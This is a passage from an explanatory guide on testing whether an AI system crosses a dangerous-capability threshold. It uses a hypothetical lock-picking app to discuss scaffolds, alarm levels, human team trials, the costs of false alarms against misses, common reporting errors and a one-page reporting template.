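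The model wording suits a decision to publish the weights, but it depends on the company's testers being about as resourceful as outsiders. The system wording is easy to check, but the company could pass by selling a poor scaffold while customers built a better one. The team wording is closest to the original threshold but slowest to test, and the company could pass by recruiting novices who put in little effort.

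### A combined rule

Assessors can use an automated test as an early warning and run trials with human participants when its results are inconclusive. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar combination of frequent automated tests and expert-led "deep dives". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds so that a model can't cross a capability threshold unnoticed before the next full assessment.

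If the lock company's scores have been rising by 5 points a month and it does a full assessment every three months, it needs a margin of 15 points. With experts at 50%, the alarm should go off at 35%. The rule could then read:

1. Test every new model with the tuned scaffold and safeguards off. A score of 35% or more sets off the alarm.
2. If a novice could hand the whole task to the system, a score of 50% or more crosses the threshold without a further trial.
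3. If the score is between 35% and 50%, or a person must do part of the task, run a team trial with the tuned scaffold. Apply the stronger safeguards until the results are in. The model crosses if the plausible range for novices, or for the most skilled quarter of them, reaches the experts' rate.
4. Test again after a new model version, a new tool, a larger token budget or the publication of a better scaffold. Repeat the team trial if a change removes a step that people used to do, and at least once a year.

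Under this rule, the model crosses the threshold for written plans because the tuned system scored 55%. For opening doors, the same score only triggers the alarm, and the company needs a trial in which people handle real locks. The existing trial isn't enough because its novices only wrote plans and used the plain scaffold.

The yearly trial is needed because the alarm can miss things. For tasks that need physical work, the automated test has to measure a part the system can do, and the company should use each team trial to check that the alarm level still makes sense. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes, warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends comparing automated scores with human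 judgements on a representative sample.

McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, but a higher score means only that the model needs more testing.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer detailed observation to statistical tests, argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no verdict. The lock company does need one, because it must decide whether to add the safeguards. But observation would still show whether novices failed because of the plan, their handling of the tool or their refusal to trust the app, and so what to watch for in the next version.

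### Comparing false alarms with misses

A false alarm delays a useful product and adds safeguards that nobody needed. A miss releases a dangerous product without them. Suppose a false alarm costs $5 million and a miss costs $200 million, mostly to other people. If p is the probability that the model really meets the threshold, and the safeguards work, the company should add them when:

p × 200 > (1 − p) × 5, or p > 5 ÷ 205 ≈ 2.4%

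Adding the safeguards can be worthwhile even if the company thinks the model is probably safe. At p = 20%, adding them costs $4 million on average (0.8 × 5), compared with $40 million for doing nothing (0.2 × 200). OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

A team trial could avoid some unnecessary safeguards, but only if it rarely misses. Imagine a trial that costs $0.5 million and correctly clears 90% of safe models:

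| Share of dangerous models the trial detects | Cost of trial | Expected cost of misses | Expected cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.5m | $4.0m | $0.4m | $4.9m |
| 99% | $0.5m | $0.4m | $0.4m | $1.3m |

If the trial had a 90% detection rate, the company would do better to skip it and add the safeguards. Researchers often plan trials for a detection rate of 80% or 90%, which is reasonable for many scientific questions but can be too low when a miss is forty times as bad as a false alarm.

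The result also depends on whose costs count. If the company counts only the $10 million that a miss would cost its shareholders, the cut-off rises to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, and at p = 20% it would release the model without the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues say that setting any risk threshold involves choosing how much weight to give the cost of safety measures. A company should publish the costs it assumed, because an outsider can't work them out from the test scores.

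False alarms can also mislead customers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that overestimating AI can lead to hasty deployment and overreliance. A locksmith who reads that the app performs at "expert level" may stop checking its plans, nearly half of which are wrong.

### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign that reveals it | How it could happen in the lock case |
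|---|---|---|
| Crediting the model with the scaffold's work | The report gives one score for "the model" and no result with a plain scaffold | "The model scores 55%", although the same weights score 25% with the plain scaffold |
| Averaging away the most skilled users | The report gives a group average but no results for individuals | "Novices reach 30%", although some may do much better |
| Using an outdated baseline | The comparison group has no date, or had older tools than the claim implies | "The app triples success", based on novices tested before rival apps existed |
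| Testing with safeguards and reporting capability | The report counts refusals as failures, or doesn't state which safeguards were on | Refusing 20% of tasks cuts 55% to 44%, below the experts |
| Changing the unit between measurement and decision | The subject changes between the results and the conclusion | "The system scored 25%, so novices can't reach expert level" |

Novices can differ widely in skill and still produce the same average. If 10 of the 40 novices succeeded 75% of the time and the other 30 succeeded 15% of the time, the average would still be 30%, but a quarter of the novices would be well above expert level. The lock company can't tell whether this is the case, because each person attempted only one lock.

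*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* found that skill at working with AI is only partly related to skill at working alone, so choosing people who do well without AI isn't a reliable way to find the best users. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more from it, but did no better alone. A trial should therefore give each person several tasks with AI, use half of them to identify the most skilled people, and measure those people on the other half. Otherwise, some novices who got lucky will be counted as experts.

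Counting refusals as failures can be acceptable if the report says so. Zhang and colleagues disclosed that they scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on a virology exercise.

### A one-page reporting template

McCaslin and colleagues recommend putting the necessary information in a single document and having an independent body confirm any sensitive details the company leaves out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists material evaluators may need to withhold, such as safety-critical data, findings that could help attackers, and test questions that might leak into training data. The template below follows the same approach, with entries for the lock case.

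| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add stronger safeguards before release |
| Harm and actor | Burglary by untrained people |
| Threshold and its unit | Novices with AI match experts without AI; human–AI team |
| Units measured | System in autonomous runs; novices and experts with the system |
| Model, scaffold and budget | March version; plain and tuned scaffolds; 10 million tokens per attempt |
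| Safeguards during tests | Off |
| Task, and what it leaves out | Written plans for difficult locks; no physical work |
| People and baseline | 20 experts and 40 novices without AI; 20 experts and 40 novices with AI; all tested in November 2026 |
| Results without AI (95% interval) | Experts 50% (30–70); novices 10% (4–23) |
| Results with AI (95% interval) | Experts 70% (48–85); novices 30% (18–45) |
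| Results for the system alone (95% interval) | Plain scaffold 25% (18–34); tuned scaffold 55% (45–64) |
| Differences between people | Unknown, because each person attempted one lock |
| Link between the units | Novices can hand the whole written task to the tuned system, so they could reach its rate |
| Rule set before testing | Alarm at 35%; threshold crossed at 50% if the system can do the whole task |
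| Assumed costs | False alarm $5 million; miss $200 million, including harm to others |
| Verdict | Crossed for written plans; unresolved for opening doors |
| What could change the verdict | A larger test in which experts score clearly above 55% |
| Next test | Team trial with real locks and the tuned scaffold, with stronger safeguards in place until it ends |
| Disagreements and withheld details | One adviser preferred the novices' 30%; an outside tester checked the unpublished locks |
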